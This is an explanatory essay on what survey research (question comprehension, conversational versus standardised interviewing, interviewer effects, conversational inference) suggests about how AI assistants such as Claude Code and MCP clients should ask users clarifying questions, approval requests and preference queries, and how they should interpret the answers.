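# What survey research teaches AI assistants about reading users' answers

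## How assistants question users and how people produce answers

AI assistants are programs that use a language model to answer requests and, increasingly, to carry out tasks such as editing files or booking travel. Many of these tasks depend on a fact or decision that only the user can supply, so the assistant stops and asks. Survey researchers have spent decades studying much the same situation, in which someone questions a stranger and relies on the reply. They have measured how far replies depart from what people know, mean or want, and they understand a good deal about why. Their field, survey methodology, developed around questionnaires that thousands of people fill in, whereas an assistant usually needs an answer from one person.

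A *structured prompt* is a question that an assistant puts to a user in a set format. It may be a form with fields for details such as a date or a number of guests. It may also be a *clarifying question*, which the assistant asks before acting because the request leaves something open, often with a short list of options. In an approval request, the assistant describes an action and asks for permission to take it. In a *preference query*, the assistant asks the user to rate an output or choose between outputs, so that it or its developer can learn what the user wants. Survey researchers call the person who answers the *respondent*, a term that also fits a user.

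Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a hotel for two nights, and the assistant asks how many people are travelling. Two adults are staying both nights and a child is joining them for only one, so the user could reasonably answer "two" or "three", though neither is quite right. The assistant then asks whether the user would prefer a quiet hotel or a central one. The user answers each question in a second or two, and the assistant will spend the user's money based on those answers.

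Such interruptions are common. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines a sample of 500,000 completed turns of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude, the company's AI model, classified why the agent had stopped. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, and to get approval in 11%. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The figures cover one product, used mostly for software work, in late 2025 and early 2026, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of the questions may have been unnecessary.

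### Two systems in use

Claude Code could always ask questions in ordinary text, but its developers thought answering them took users too long, according to Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026). They first added a list of questions to the tool that presents a plan, which confused the model because it had to deliver a plan and questions about that plan at the same time. Then they had the model write its questions in a special text format, but it would add sentences, drop options or abandon the format. Their third attempt was AskUserQuestion, a tool that the model can call at any point. It opens a window showing the questions, and the agent waits until the user answers.

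According to Anthropic's current documentation, each call can hold one to four questions with two to four options each. Each question has a header of at most twelve characters, each option has a label and a description, and a setting lets the user pick several options. In one of Anthropic's samples, the question is "How should I format the output?" and the options are "Summary" and "Detailed". The reply pairs the question with the chosen option's label, so the only new information the model receives is one word that it wrote itself.

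Users who don't want any of the listed options can type their own answer in a row marked "Other". According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, the program passes this text on in neutral wording so that the model follows it even if the user has written "wait" or "explain first". Questions stay open indefinitely by default, but users can set a limit of one, five or ten minutes. When the time runs out, the window closes and submits whatever options the user had ticked, even if the user hadn't finished choosing, with a note to the model that the user may be away.

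Approval requests in the same software never time out. They show the user the tool the agent is about to use and the exact input, such as a command that deletes a file. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* lists several possible replies besides yes and no. A user can approve an altered version of the action, and the model then sees the result but isn't told about the change. A user can also approve the action and save a rule that lets matching requests skip the prompt in future. A "yes" may therefore cover one command or a whole class of future ones, depending on which button the user pressed. On several paid plans, sessions now begin in a mode where an automatic classifier decides most of these requests for the user, so those users see fewer of them than they would have at the start of 2026.

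The Model Context Protocol takes a more general approach. It is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside services, such as a calendar or a travel company's booking system. The service is called a *server*, the part of the application that communicates with it is a *client*, and a request for information from the user is an *elicitation*. Elicitation was already part of the June 2025 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025), under which applications *should* let users review and change their answers before sending them. Under *Elicitation* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), part of the 28 July 2026 version, clients *must* do so when they show a form.

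A server that needs something from the user sends a message and a description of a form, and the client draws the form on the screen. (For passwords, payment details and other secrets the server has to send the user to a web page instead.) Every field has a type:

- text, with optional limits on length and formats such as an email address or a date
- a number, with an optional minimum and maximum
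- a yes/no value
- a choice of one or several items from a list

Fields cannot be nested, which keeps the forms simple to display but makes it hard for a server to request a list of guests with the nights each one stays. Any field may have a default value, and clients that support defaults should pre-fill the form with them. In one sample field in the specification, users choose their favourite colour, with red already selected. Researchers have studied pre-filled answers extensively because people who want to save effort tend to leave them unchanged.

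Three outcomes are possible. *Accept* means the user explicitly approved and submitted the form. *Decline* means the user explicitly refused. *Cancel* means the user dismissed the form without choosing, for example by closing the window or pressing Escape. It also covers a browser that failed to load. The specification suggests offering alternatives after a decline and asking again later after a cancel. Many ordinary dialog boxes lose this sensible distinction by treating a closed window as a "no".

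Accept is the hardest of the three replies to interpret. The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* guide for TypeScript programmers describes a client setting that fills in defaults for any field the user left out, before the server receives the reply. In the guide's example, a report comes out as a PDF although the user never picked a format, and the server cannot distinguish this from a deliberate choice of PDF. According to the Model Context Protocol's *elicitation* notes for Python programmers, a client that is itself an agent may generate the answer automatically instead of asking anyone.

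Model Context Protocol's *Understanding MCP clients* gives an example similar to the hotel booking. A travel service asks the user to confirm flights and a hotel in Barcelona for $3,000. The same form asks for a seat (window, aisle or no preference), a room (sea view, city view or garden view) and travel insurance for $150, which defaults to "no". Only the confirmation is required. The room question, unlike the seat question, doesn't offer "no preference", so a user who doesn't care about the room has to leave it blank and hope that the server interprets the blank correctly. The user can send an approval, two preferences and a default they may never have noticed with one press of a button.

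Other developers have adopted the same pattern. Forms of this kind became a stable part of the Agent Client Protocol in July 2026, as announced in *elicitation stabilized* (2026). LangChain's *ASK_USER_TOOL_DESCRIPTION* defines a similar tool for agents, with an "Other" option on every list.

### From question to answer

Survey researchers commonly describe how people answer questions with a four-stage model, which Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988) applied to attitude questions in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*. They treated an attitude as a network of beliefs, images, feelings and remembered experiences in long-term memory. Sometimes a person has already stored a judgement there and reports it. More often, the person has to build an answer on the spot by understanding the question, retrieving relevant material, forming a judgement and selecting a response.

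To understand a question, people have to work out what it is about, and when they are unsure they look for clues nearby. Tourangeau and Rasinski asked people whether they favoured the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure measure before the US Congress. When neutral questions came first, 12.5% favoured it and 62.5% said they didn't know. When a block of questions about inflation came immediately before, 27.5% favoured it and 55% didn't know. When the same inflation questions were scattered through the questionnaire, only 8.8% favoured it. Respondents had apparently taken the block as a hint that the bill was meant to fight inflation. In a repeat with a different unfamiliar issue, the effect disappeared when the wording made clear what the issue was, which is good evidence that the effect came from how people understood the question. The hotel question is similarly unclear, because "how many people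 are travelling" might refer to the whole party or to the people who need a bed on both nights.

When people answer a question, they recall only a sample of what they believe about the subject. The beliefs that come to mind first are the most accessible ones, for example because the person used them recently or because something in the situation points to them. How accessible a belief is has only a loose connection with how important it is. A user who has just been reading about a museum may think of walking distance when the assistant asks about hotels, and remember only after paying that passing motorbikes wake their child.

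At the judgement stage the respondent combines what came to mind. Tourangeau and Rasinski borrowed a description of this step from the psychologist Norman Anderson. The person places each consideration on a scale, gives it a weight, and then merges them, perhaps by averaging:

J = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … )

Here *s* is the position of a consideration on the scale and *w* its weight. Let +1 stand for "quiet" and −1 for "central". If the child's sleep sits at +1 with weight 3, and the museum at −0.5 with weight 2, the result is (3 − 1) / 5 = +0.4, and the user says "quiet". If only the museum comes to mind, the result is −0.5 and the same user says "central". The numbers are invented, and people presumably don't do this arithmetic consciously, but the example shows how a lapse at one stage can reverse the answer even though the person's views haven't changed. Judgement can also go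 wrong by itself, when the respondent gives one conspicuous consideration too much weight or compares against an odd standard, such as the noisiest hotel they ever slept in.

In the last step, selection, the respondent has to fit their judgement to one of the options offered, and it may not fit. For example, "quiet, but within walking distance of the station" may match neither option in a two-way choice. People also edit their answers to agree with something they said earlier or to make a better impression, so the final answer can be a compromise between what they think and what seems acceptable.

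Tourangeau and Rasinski concluded that even when an attitude is stable, the process that turns it into an answer "need not be very reliable". A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that a user has changed their mind. They also expected people in survey interviews to go through the stages superficially, because respondents have little interest and little time. A user booking a trip has more at stake than a survey respondent, which should encourage more careful answers, but the user also wants to finish quickly. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question.

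### Error, reliability and validity

Survey researchers separate error that scatters from error that leans. *Random error* varies unpredictably from one answer to the next, too high here and too low there. *Bias* pushes answers in the same direction each time. For a question with a numerical answer, a simple way to write this is

answer = true value + bias + random error.

The distinction matters because averaging reduces random error but not bias. If the random errors of different people are independent, averaging over *n* respondents divides their typical size by √n, so with 400 respondents it shrinks to a twentieth. An assistant reading a single user's answer has no other respondents to average over, so neither the random error nor the bias is reduced.

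*Reliability* is the degree to which a question gets the same answer when it is asked again in the same circumstances. Random error lowers it. *Validity* is the degree to which an answer reflects what the asker thinks it reflects. An answer can be reliable without being valid. A user who takes "how many people are travelling" to mean the whole party will answer "three" every time, and an assistant that reads this as three guests on both nights will pay for a bed that stays empty on one night. The answer to "quiet or central" is more likely to be unreliable, because it depends on what the user happened to think of.

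Software developers use "valid" in a narrower sense. A form can check that a reply is a whole number between 1 and 10, and the number 3 passes whatever the user meant by it. The TypeScript guide describes form replies as "schema-valid, still untrusted", and its sample code for deleting a dataset checks whether the user ticked the confirmation box even after the user accepts.

Preference queries have a well-documented validity problem. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) gathers findings that people rating AI outputs reward features other than those they are supposed to judge. They prefer responses that agree with them, and they judge assertive responses to be more factual than they are. Ratings may also vary partly because people judge differently on different occasions, which is a reliability problem. The French government's site compar:IA collects users' votes on language models'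 responses, and *compar:IA* (2026) acknowledges that some users may not read both responses carefully before voting. Developers train models on judgements like these through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), so whatever the votes actually measure shapes how the models behave.

### From many respondents to one user

In *Position*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) made the case for bringing survey methods to AI. They wrote about labels, the judgements on text, images and model outputs that developers use to train models. They observed that a labelling screen looks much like a web survey, and used the four stages to predict where labels would go wrong. They also pointed out that respondents can move backwards through the stages, for example by reinterpreting the question after reading the options.

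Eckman and colleagues' best direct evidence was an experiment by Kern and colleagues (2023), who asked people to mark tweets as hate speech or as offensive language. Some labellers saw both questions on one screen and others saw them on two. Those who saw two screens used both labels more often, and models trained on their data performed better on several measures. Survey researchers had already found a similar effect, with people answering separate yes/no questions more carefully than lists of tick boxes. Much of the rest of Eckman and colleagues' paper consists of hypotheses. They knew of no research, for example, on whether plainer wording in the instructions improves labels.

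Their subject was training data, though, and an assistant in the middle of a task uses answers differently. Survey researchers use them to estimate something about a population. To learn what share of US adults lack health insurance, they ask a sample and report a proportion, and they never act on any one person's reply. People who collect labels want patterns that let a model predict new cases. The hotel assistant has to book a room for this family, so it can't average away errors that would cancel out across a thousand respondents.

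If 60% of people choose the quiet hotel when an assistant asks about location first, and 50% do when it asks about price first, a survey researcher can give each order to half the sample. The combined figure is then about 55%, no single order has distorted everyone's answers, and comparing the halves reveals the ten-point effect. This is a limited remedy even for a group. Eckman and colleagues, discussing labels, write that randomising "does not eliminate" the effect. It doesn't correct one user's answer at all, because that user saw only one order and may or may not have been swayed by it. Randomising the order only makes the direction of the push a matter of luck. A company that randomises across many users can still learn how large the effect is, and an assistant could use that knowledge to decide how much weight to give a single reply, but this is a different use of randomisation from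 the one in surveys.

Unlike a questionnaire, an assistant can draw on the earlier conversation, in which the user may have mentioned the child. It can also ask again, or ask about the point that looks doubtful, whereas a survey interviewer usually has to accept the reply and move on. Both advantages have drawbacks. The earlier conversation can shift the user's answers, as context did on the Monetary Control Bill, and nobody designed it with measurement in mind. Asking again takes the user's time, which was the complaint that led Anthropic to build AskUserQuestion.

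The assistant also writes its own questions. In Anthropic's system, the model composes both the question and the options, and the developer of the surrounding application cannot add any to that flow. This lets the question fit the task closely, but it removes the safeguard of testing. Many survey organisations spend weeks or months drafting questions, trying them out on people and revising them until most readers understand them the same way. A question composed in the middle of a booking hasn't been tested this way, so no one has checked how a family whose child is staying for one night would understand "How many people are travelling?"

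## Misunderstood questions and what explaining them achieves

Testing the hotel question on other people would help, but it would mostly reveal common misunderstandings, and this family's difficulty comes from its own plans. Every word in "How many people are travelling?" is ordinary, and a couple without children would answer correctly without thinking.

*Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey* (Conrad and Schober, 2000) gives a similar example from the Current Population Survey, the source of the US unemployment rate. Interviewers for that survey ask people whether they had more than one job last week. Someone who babysits for several families understands every word but can't tell whether that counts as one job or several. The official answer is one, which few babysitters would guess. The survey's definition treats the same type of work for several employers as a single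 job in occupations where having several employers is common.

This is a *complicated mapping*, meaning that it is unclear how the respondent's circumstances fit the terms of the question. Someone who babysits for one family has a straightforward mapping, although the interviewer reads both people the same words. Similarly, anyone who bought an end table can safely say they bought household furniture, but someone who bought a floor lamp has to guess whether it counts (officially, it doesn't). Whether a question is clear depends partly on who is answering it, so no single wording will suit everyone.

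Even plain questions have this problem. Conrad and Schober's *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys* describes a study in which 125 New Yorkers answered government questions about tobacco, beginning with whether they had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives. Some people counted cigars or marijuana, and some left out cigarettes they hadn't bought themselves. As a result, 10% of respondents were wrongly classed as smokers or non-smokers and went on to the wrong set of questions. Across the questionnaire, people's understanding differed from the official definition on at least one point 59% of the time, but their answers were unreliable in only 45% of those cases. A misunderstanding does no harm if it's about something that doesn't apply to the person. For example, someone who hasn't moved house will answer a question about moving expenses correctly,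 whatever they think the term covers.

### Standard words or standard meanings

Survey researchers have long disagreed about what an interviewer should do when a respondent, such as a babysitter, asks what counts as a job. Under *standardised interviewing*, which Floyd Fowler and Thomas Mangione set out in a 1990 book, the interviewer reads every respondent the same words and, if asked for help, repeats the question or says something like "Whatever it means to you" instead of explaining it. A survey compares many people's answers, and if only some of them hear an explanation, respondents have in effect answered different questions. Interviewers who improvise might also mislead people or nudge them towards a particular answer.

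Lucy Suchman and Brigitte Jordan argued at about the same time that this rule takes away people's normal way of understanding each other, which is to talk until both believe they mean the same thing. Schober and Conrad developed this idea into *conversational interviewing*, in which the interviewer reads the question as written and may then explain it in any words, even if the respondent hasn't asked. Like Fowler and Mangione, they wanted comparable answers, but they tried to get them by keeping the question's meaning constant rather than its wording.

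The strict rule can lead interviewers to record wrong answers. In one telephone survey that Conrad and Schober quote, an interviewer asked whether the respondent had done any work for pay in the previous week. The respondent was still getting paid, but school was out. The interviewer replied, as her training required, that it was up to the respondent, and treated the answer as a yes, although it should have been a no by the survey's definition.

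Few organisations follow either method strictly. Conrad and Schober found that one set of training materials for the Current Population Survey told interviewers to repeat a misunderstood question word for word, while another set told the same interviewers to clear up misunderstandings before moving on.

### Three experiments

To find out which method produces more accurate answers, researchers need to know the right answers. In a laboratory experiment published in 1997, Schober and Conrad therefore had people answer about fictional scenarios instead of their own lives. *How Interviewers' Conversational Flexibility Affects the Accuracy of Survey Data* describes the design. Respondents received floor plans, shopping receipts and descriptions of people's work. Twenty-two professional interviewers from the US Census Bureau, half trained in each method, telephoned the laboratory and asked twelve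 questions from government surveys without seeing the scenarios. Half of the scenarios fitted the questions straightforwardly and half were complicated. For example, one floor plan showed a small room with a single bathroom fixture, and the respondent had to say how many half bathrooms the house had. The official definition requires two fixtures, so the room didn't count.

Accuracy was similar in standardised and conversational interviews when the mapping was straightforward (97% and 98%), but when it was complicated, accuracy was 28% in standardised interviews and 87% in conversational ones. Later accounts often describe this gain loosely. In their report on the national study, for instance, Conrad and Schober call the conversational answers "almost 60 percent more accurate", although the difference is 59 percentage points and accuracy roughly tripled.

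The median interview also became more than three times as long. In *When and How Should Survey Interviewers Clarify Question Meaning?*, Schober, Conrad and Fricker tested three compromises that might take less time. Their 1999 study used the same questions and scenarios with 33 new interviewers and 66 new respondents. Some interviewers explained only when a respondent explicitly asked, either by reading out the official definition or in their own words. Others could also volunteer help but had to read out the definition. The table combines this study's median durations with the accuracy figures from Conrad and Schober's later review.

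| When the interviewer explained | How | Correct answers, complicated mappings | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 28% | 3.41 min |
| Only on request | Reading the definition | 59% | 7.83 min |
| Only on request | In their own words | 55% | 7.43 min |
| Whenever it seemed useful | Reading the definition | 66% | 7.62 min |
| Whenever it seemed useful | In their own words | 87% | 11.47 min |

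The three compromises didn't differ reliably from one another, but all were much better than no explanation. Among the four groups that received explanations, volunteering help made a clear difference, while whether the interviewer read or paraphrased mattered less. The content of the explanation also mattered. In 26 of 272 cases, the interviewer gave only parts of the definition that were irrelevant to the respondent's problem, and those respondents did little better than people who received no help.

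Schober and colleagues calculated that each additional minute brought about 7% more accuracy. This figure comes from the table, where (87 − 28) / (11.47 − 3.41) is about 7.3. The gain is in percentage points and applies only to the complicated mappings. Over all twelve questions, it is about half as large, because nearly everyone answered the other half correctly anyway. The calculation uses five group averages, so it can't predict what one more minute would do for a particular person. In the fully conversational interviews, much of the extra time went on straightforward questions that needed no discussion. An interviewer who could tell which answers were doubtful would get more accuracy for the same time.

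The researchers had designed half of the laboratory scenarios to be complicated. Conrad and Schober ran the national study of 2000 to see whether such cases are common in real life. Twenty professional interviewers telephoned 227 people across the United States and asked them ten questions about their homes and recent purchases. About a week later, a different interviewer asked each person the same questions. The first interview was always standardised. The second was standardised for 118 people, chosen at random, and conversational for the other 109.

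The researchers couldn't check the true answers this time, so they used two indirect measures. The first was how many answers people changed in the second interview. They changed 21.8% when it was conversational and 11.0% when it was standardised, which is about normal for large government surveys. Changed answers aren't necessarily more accurate, so the interviewers also asked everyone who reported a purchase to list what they had bought. In the second interview, 57% of the listed purchases fitted the official definition in the standardised group, compared with 95% in the conversational group. The two groups' percentages had been almost identical in the first interview, at 56% and 58%.

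One respondent said five people lived in her home, then mentioned a sister at college who came back for the summer. The standardised interviewer asked how many she would say lived there, and she repeated "five". A week later the conversational interviewer explained that the survey leaves out people away at school, and she changed her answer to four.

In their later review, Conrad and Schober took the additional 11% of changed answers as a rough estimate of how often real circumstances are complicated. This is much lower than the 43% of purchases that didn't fit the definition, probably because counting a wrong item often doesn't change the answer. Someone who bought both a table and a lamp is right to say yes to the furniture question, even if they wrongly count the lamp. The conversational interviewers also warned people that official definitions might differ from their own and urged them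 to ask questions, so, as Conrad and Schober acknowledge, the results don't separate the effect of the warning from that of the explanations. The median interview took nine minutes instead of five.

### Why so few people ask for help

Despite this encouragement, hardly anyone in the national study asked for an explanation. Conrad and Schober transcribed 17 of the conversational interviews, which covered 165 questions. The interviewers explained 143 of them, and 137 of those explanations (96%) were unrequested. Often the interviewer added part of the definition straight after reading the question, before the respondent could speak. Most of this help was unnecessary, in that 76% of the explanations didn't change the answer. But respondents who needed an explanation rarely said so, so interviewers who waited for a request would have missed nearly all of them.

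Laboratory respondents asked for help more often, perhaps because so many of their scenarios were odd. In the 1997 experiment, they asked in 39% of complicated cases according to the original report, or 47% according to the later review. By either figure, they didn't ask in more than half of those cases. People may not realise they have misunderstood, or they may find asking tiresome or embarrassing.

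Another experiment by Conrad and Schober helps separate these reasons. They put the same questions into a computer questionnaire, with definitions one click away and no interviewer to judge anyone. When the instructions said that people needed the definitions to be sure of understanding correctly, respondents opened them in 83% of complicated cases. When the instructions said only that definitions were available, respondents opened them in 23%, less often than on the telephone. Easy access to help was therefore not enough, because people also had to suspect that they needed it.

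Users have more at stake than survey respondents, and some evidence suggests they will be more careful. In another experiment in the review, one group answered a survey question about how many bedrooms a house had, while another had to look up the rent for the same house in a table arranged by number of bedrooms. The rent group checked the definition of a bedroom in 47.7% of complicated cases, against 23.4% for the survey group. People with a goal of their own therefore checked about twice as often, but they still went ahead without checking in about half of these cases.

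A hint in the question can also prompt people to check what it means. When a survey asked how many people lived in a house and added that live-in servants count, people whose scenario contained no servants opened the full definition 42.7% of the time, compared with 25.0% when the question had no hint. They seem to have realized from the hint that "living in a house" was less simple than it looked.

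These experiments used human interviewers or ordinary web pages. *Comprehension and engagement in survey interviews with virtual agents* (Conrad, Schober and colleagues, 2015) tested something closer to an AI assistant. Its 73 participants spoke to an animated face called Derek, which they believed was automatic, although a person was secretly choosing its replies. Accuracy on complicated mappings was 50.9% when Derek could explain the questions and 25.9% when it could only repeat them or give neutral prompts. Participants explicitly asked for help in 35.2% of the complicated cases, even though the researchers had told them that they might need it to answer accurately. People will evidently accept explanations from what they take to be a machine. The gain was less than half of what human interviewers achieved by telephone in 1997, but the two experiments differed in too many ways to attribute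 the smaller gain to the animated face.

### Whether explanations steer the answers

Interviewers in these studies mostly explained correctly, though Fowler and Mangione's worry about misleading explanations is reasonable. In the 1997 experiment, about 7% of interviewers' explanations included some wrong information, and respondents still gave the right answer in more than half of those cases. In the national study, 116 of the 121 definitions the researchers checked were accurate.

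Interviewers might still differ in what they choose to explain and how, so that a person's answer depends on who happened to call. Survey researchers call such differences *interviewer effects*. They often measure them as the share of all the variation in answers that lies between interviewers:

ρ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ² is the variance between interviewers and σ² is the variance among people who spoke to the same interviewer. If ρ is zero, answers don't vary by interviewer.

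*Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?* (West, Conrad and colleagues, 2018) tested this in a face-to-face survey in Germany, and *Designing Studies for Comparing Interviewer Variance Components in Two Groups* (West, 2019) gives the details. Sixty interviewers worked in 15 areas, with two in each area trained in each method. The researchers randomly assigned people to interviewers and could check some answers against official employment records. Conversational interviewing significantly increased the variance between interviewers on only 5 of 55 measures, and on those the improvement in accuracy more than made up for the increase.

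The comparison uses the mean squared error, a standard measure of how far an estimate tends to be from the truth:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

If explanations remove a large bias and add a little variance, total error falls. West also warned that some variance increases were substantial and suggested that interviewers may have applied the method unevenly. Mittereder, Durow and colleagues (2018), in *Interviewer-respondent interactions in conversational and standardized interviewing*, examined 111 of the German interviews and found that interviewers often explained questions to people who had shown no sign of confusion.

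The German result is reassuring for surveys but less so for assistants. When thirty people explain a question, as the conversational interviewers did in Germany, some of their peculiarities cancel out. If one model explains questions to millions of users, there may be little variation between "interviewers", but a mistaken explanation the model tends to give would bias everyone's answers, and comparing copies of the model wouldn't reveal the bias.

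All of this concerns factual questions. Conrad and Schober said in 2000 that they did not intend their results to extend to opinions, because it was unclear whether anyone could explain an opinion question without influencing the answer. Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun (2020), in *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions*, tested explanations for both kinds of question with 490 respondents to a US consumer survey. At the end of the interview, respondents answered five factual and five opinion questions again, about half of them with explanations. On factual questions, 9.0% of answers changed with explanations and 6.8% without. On opinion questions, 27.8% changed with explanations and 19.7% without. Hubbard and colleagues concluded that explanations improve both kinds of answer.

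For opinions, that conclusion goes further than the evidence. Opinions can't be checked against a list of purchases, so the researchers had to treat a changed answer as an improved one, even though a definition could also change answers by steering people. Most of the effect came from definitions of the answer options. One said that driving while drowsy was "extremely risky" only if it caused an accident every time. After hearing this, many people would no longer choose that answer, however dangerous they thought drowsy driving was. The overall pattern remained when the researchers left that question out, but steering could also explain changed answers to the other questions. When the definition concerned a term in the question itself, 20% of answers changed with explanations and 17% without, which is not a reliable difference.

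A developer who collects preference queries faces the same problem. Defining "helpful" for the people who compare two outputs should make their ratings more uniform, which helps if the developer wants them to apply that definition. But if the developer wants to learn what users themselves find helpful, raters may use the supplied definition instead of their own.

The study by Hubbard and colleagues is more useful on the timing of explanations. Among interviewers who often explained questions in advance, 24% of answers changed when the explanation came before the respondent could speak, compared with 35% when it followed a pause, an "um" or some other sign of trouble. Interviewers who scored well on a test of reading other people's tone of voice almost never explained in advance, and they finished sooner with the same amount of change in answers.

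### Language models as interviewers

Researchers began testing language models as survey interviewers before they had agreed on terms, and *conversational interviewing* now has two meanings. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) uses the term for open-ended interviews in which a model follows an agenda and collects people's views in their own words. It treats the use of models to clarify questions within a fixed survey as a separate line of research. No one seems to have run a full equivalent of the 1997 experiment yet, in which a language model would explain the questions and researchers would check the answers against official definitions.

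Spoken systems have had more basic problems. The AI interviewer in *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) sometimes misheard uncommon words, and in the first round of calls it and the respondent sometimes each waited in silence for the other to speak. The developers later improved the speech recognition and had the program prompt people after a silence. Mishearing adds a second risk of misunderstanding, because the interviewer may get the answer wrong even when the respondent understands the question.

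One way to catch such errors is to tell people how the program has interpreted their answers. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025) tested this in a web survey of 1,800 people. For one group, a chatbot based on GPT-3 read each typed answer, assigned it to a category and asked the respondent whether the category was right. Three human coders later judged a sample of the same answers. When people were asked where they got their news, they accepted 93% of the chatbot's categories, but most of the coders agreed with only 61%. When people explained their view of the economy, the figures were 96% and 67%.

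Barari and colleagues attribute the gap to acquiescence, the tendency to say yes whatever the content. The gap could also arise because respondents know what they meant, while coders see only what they typed. That probably doesn't explain all of it, since respondents chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time and coders used it for 10% to 40% of answers. Current models would make fewer mistakes than this chatbot did, so people would have fewer wrong interpretations to accept. But a user's "yes" to "Did I understand you correctly?" is still weaker evidence than it appears.

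### How an assistant should ask and check

Users seldom ask what a question means, so the assistant should put the relevant part of the definition into the question. This works when a few misreadings cause most of the misunderstandings. In Conrad and Schober's national study, 130 of the 139 misunderstandings of a question about moving expenses came from people counting their own travel costs or the hire of a truck, when the question covered only professional movers. Adding a few words would have prevented most of them. The furniture question was harder to fix, because people misunderstood 23 of the 26 parts of its definition and no short addition could cover them all.

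An assistant has an advantage here because it usually knows what it needs the answer for. A hotel charges for the people who sleep there, so the assistant can ask "How many people will sleep at the hotel on Friday, and how many on Saturday?" The family can answer this without working out who counts as travelling. In a tool like AskUserQuestion, the description below each option can give the same information, for example that "3 guests" means three people on both nights.

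If the assistant asks the original question anyway, the user might type "two of us, and my son comes on Saturday", which describes their circumstances and leaves the assistant to decide how they fit the question. Survey respondents do this too, and more often when their circumstances are hard to match to the question. When an interviewer in the national study asked about expenses for home repairs, one person said they had "had some plumbing work done". This sounded like a yes, but the interviewer explained that only work they had paid someone else to do would count. The household had done the plumbing itself, so the correct answer was no.

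An assistant should therefore treat such a description as a sign of difficulty and work out the answer from the facts. Replying "So is that two or three?" would repeat the mistake of the interviewer who asked how many people the student's sister would *say* lived there. The difficulty is harder to notice in a form that accepts only a whole number. The user can't enter the remark about Saturday and has to pick two or three, so the assistant never learns about the doubt. A comment box next to the number would preserve the remark.

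People also give less deliberate signs. Conrad's *Conversational Interviewing* summarises a 2012 study in which hesitant answers were less reliable than fluent ones, both face to face and on the telephone. Typed replies contain fewer such clues, but software can measure how long an answer took. In one simulated spoken system, people who answered very quickly or very slowly benefited most from an explanation. A slow reply to an assistant is more ambiguous, though, because the user may have been doing something else.

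Before spending money or doing anything else hard to undo, the assistant should say how it has interpreted the answer. Because people readily accepted the chatbot's categories, it should describe what it is about to do: "I'll book a double room for both nights and add a bed for your son on Saturday only." A parent whose son is also staying on Friday would probably spot the error in that sentence more easily than in "Three guests, correct?" This is plausible, but Barari and colleagues' experiment didn't test it. The assistant could also ask whether the extra bed is for Saturday or for both nights, so that the parent can't simply answer "yes".

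The survey evidence carries over better when a question's terms have an official definition. In the laboratory experiments, an answer was correct if it matched what a government agency meant by "job" or "furniture", and the conversational interviewer's task was to get respondents to use that meaning. Some of an assistant's questions also depend on set definitions. An airline decides which children count as infants, and a parent who has a different idea will buy the wrong ticket, so the assistant should explain the airline's rule. An approval request also has a fixed meaning, because the program will do a specific thing whatever the user has in mind. If a user agrees to delete "old files", the command will delete whichever files it matches, so the assistant needs to show the user those files.

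For "Would you prefer a quiet hotel?", by contrast, the user's own meaning of "quiet" is the standard, so the assistant has to ask which noises matter to them. If it instead defined a quiet hotel as one far from any nightclub, the user might accept that definition and answer accordingly. That would be a success by the standards of the 1997 experiment, but the family could still end up above a road full of motorbikes.

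## What users infer from the wording and the options

People accept a questioner's definition of "quiet" because they assume, as in any conversation, that the other person has a reason for giving it. In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice described this as a *cooperative principle* with four maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the listener needs but no more (quantity), say only what they believe and have evidence for (quality), stick to what is relevant (relation) and be clear (manner). Listeners expect speakers to follow these rules and use that expectation to infer what is left unsaid. If a friend asks "Shall we eat at the Italian place or the Thai one?", the listener concludes that both are open and that the friend doesn't want to go to the curry house next door, although the friend said neither.

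In *Judgement in a Social Context*, Schwarz (1993) applied this idea to surveys and psychology experiments. He argued that people treat everything a researcher shows them as relevant, including details the researcher considers mere formatting, such as the numbers on a scale. Bless, Strack and Schwarz (1992) pointed out in *The Informative Functions of Research Procedures* that people usually can't ask what a questionnaire means, so they rely on these clues more than they would in conversation.

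Schwarz and three colleagues tested this in 1991 with a modified version of an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Participants read about a man who took no interest in politics and spent his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. They knew that he came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and had to estimate the probability that he was an engineer. Those who thought a psychologist had written the description gave an average estimate of .76. Those who thought a computer had assembled it from randomly drawn sentences gave .40, not far above the .30 expected from the group's make-up alone. Both groups read the same words but had different ideas of why they were there. The second group had good reason to discount the description, because random sentences are poorer evidence about a man than a psychologist's summary.

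### Questions about things that don't exist

Survey researchers sometimes ask about invented laws or organisations to see how many people will express an opinion anyway. According to Schwarz, about 30% to 50% typically do. Schwarz thought these people were being cooperative. Asking about a law implies that it exists, so respondents work out what it probably is and give their opinion of that. Some researchers had instead concluded that people answer at random, by a "mental flip of a coin".

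In an experiment from the same group, German students rated their support for an "educational contribution" that the researchers had made up. Some had just estimated the average tuition fee at US universities, and others the amount that the Swedish government pays each student. Bless and colleagues report average support of 2.8 on an 8-point scale after the question about fees and 4.7 after the one about Swedish payments. When the students then explained what they thought the contribution was, their explanations reflected the earlier question. Tourangeau and Rasinski's respondents had done much the same with the Monetary Control Bill, which was a real bill. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious Issues Revisited*, also concluded that people look for the likely meaning of such questions.

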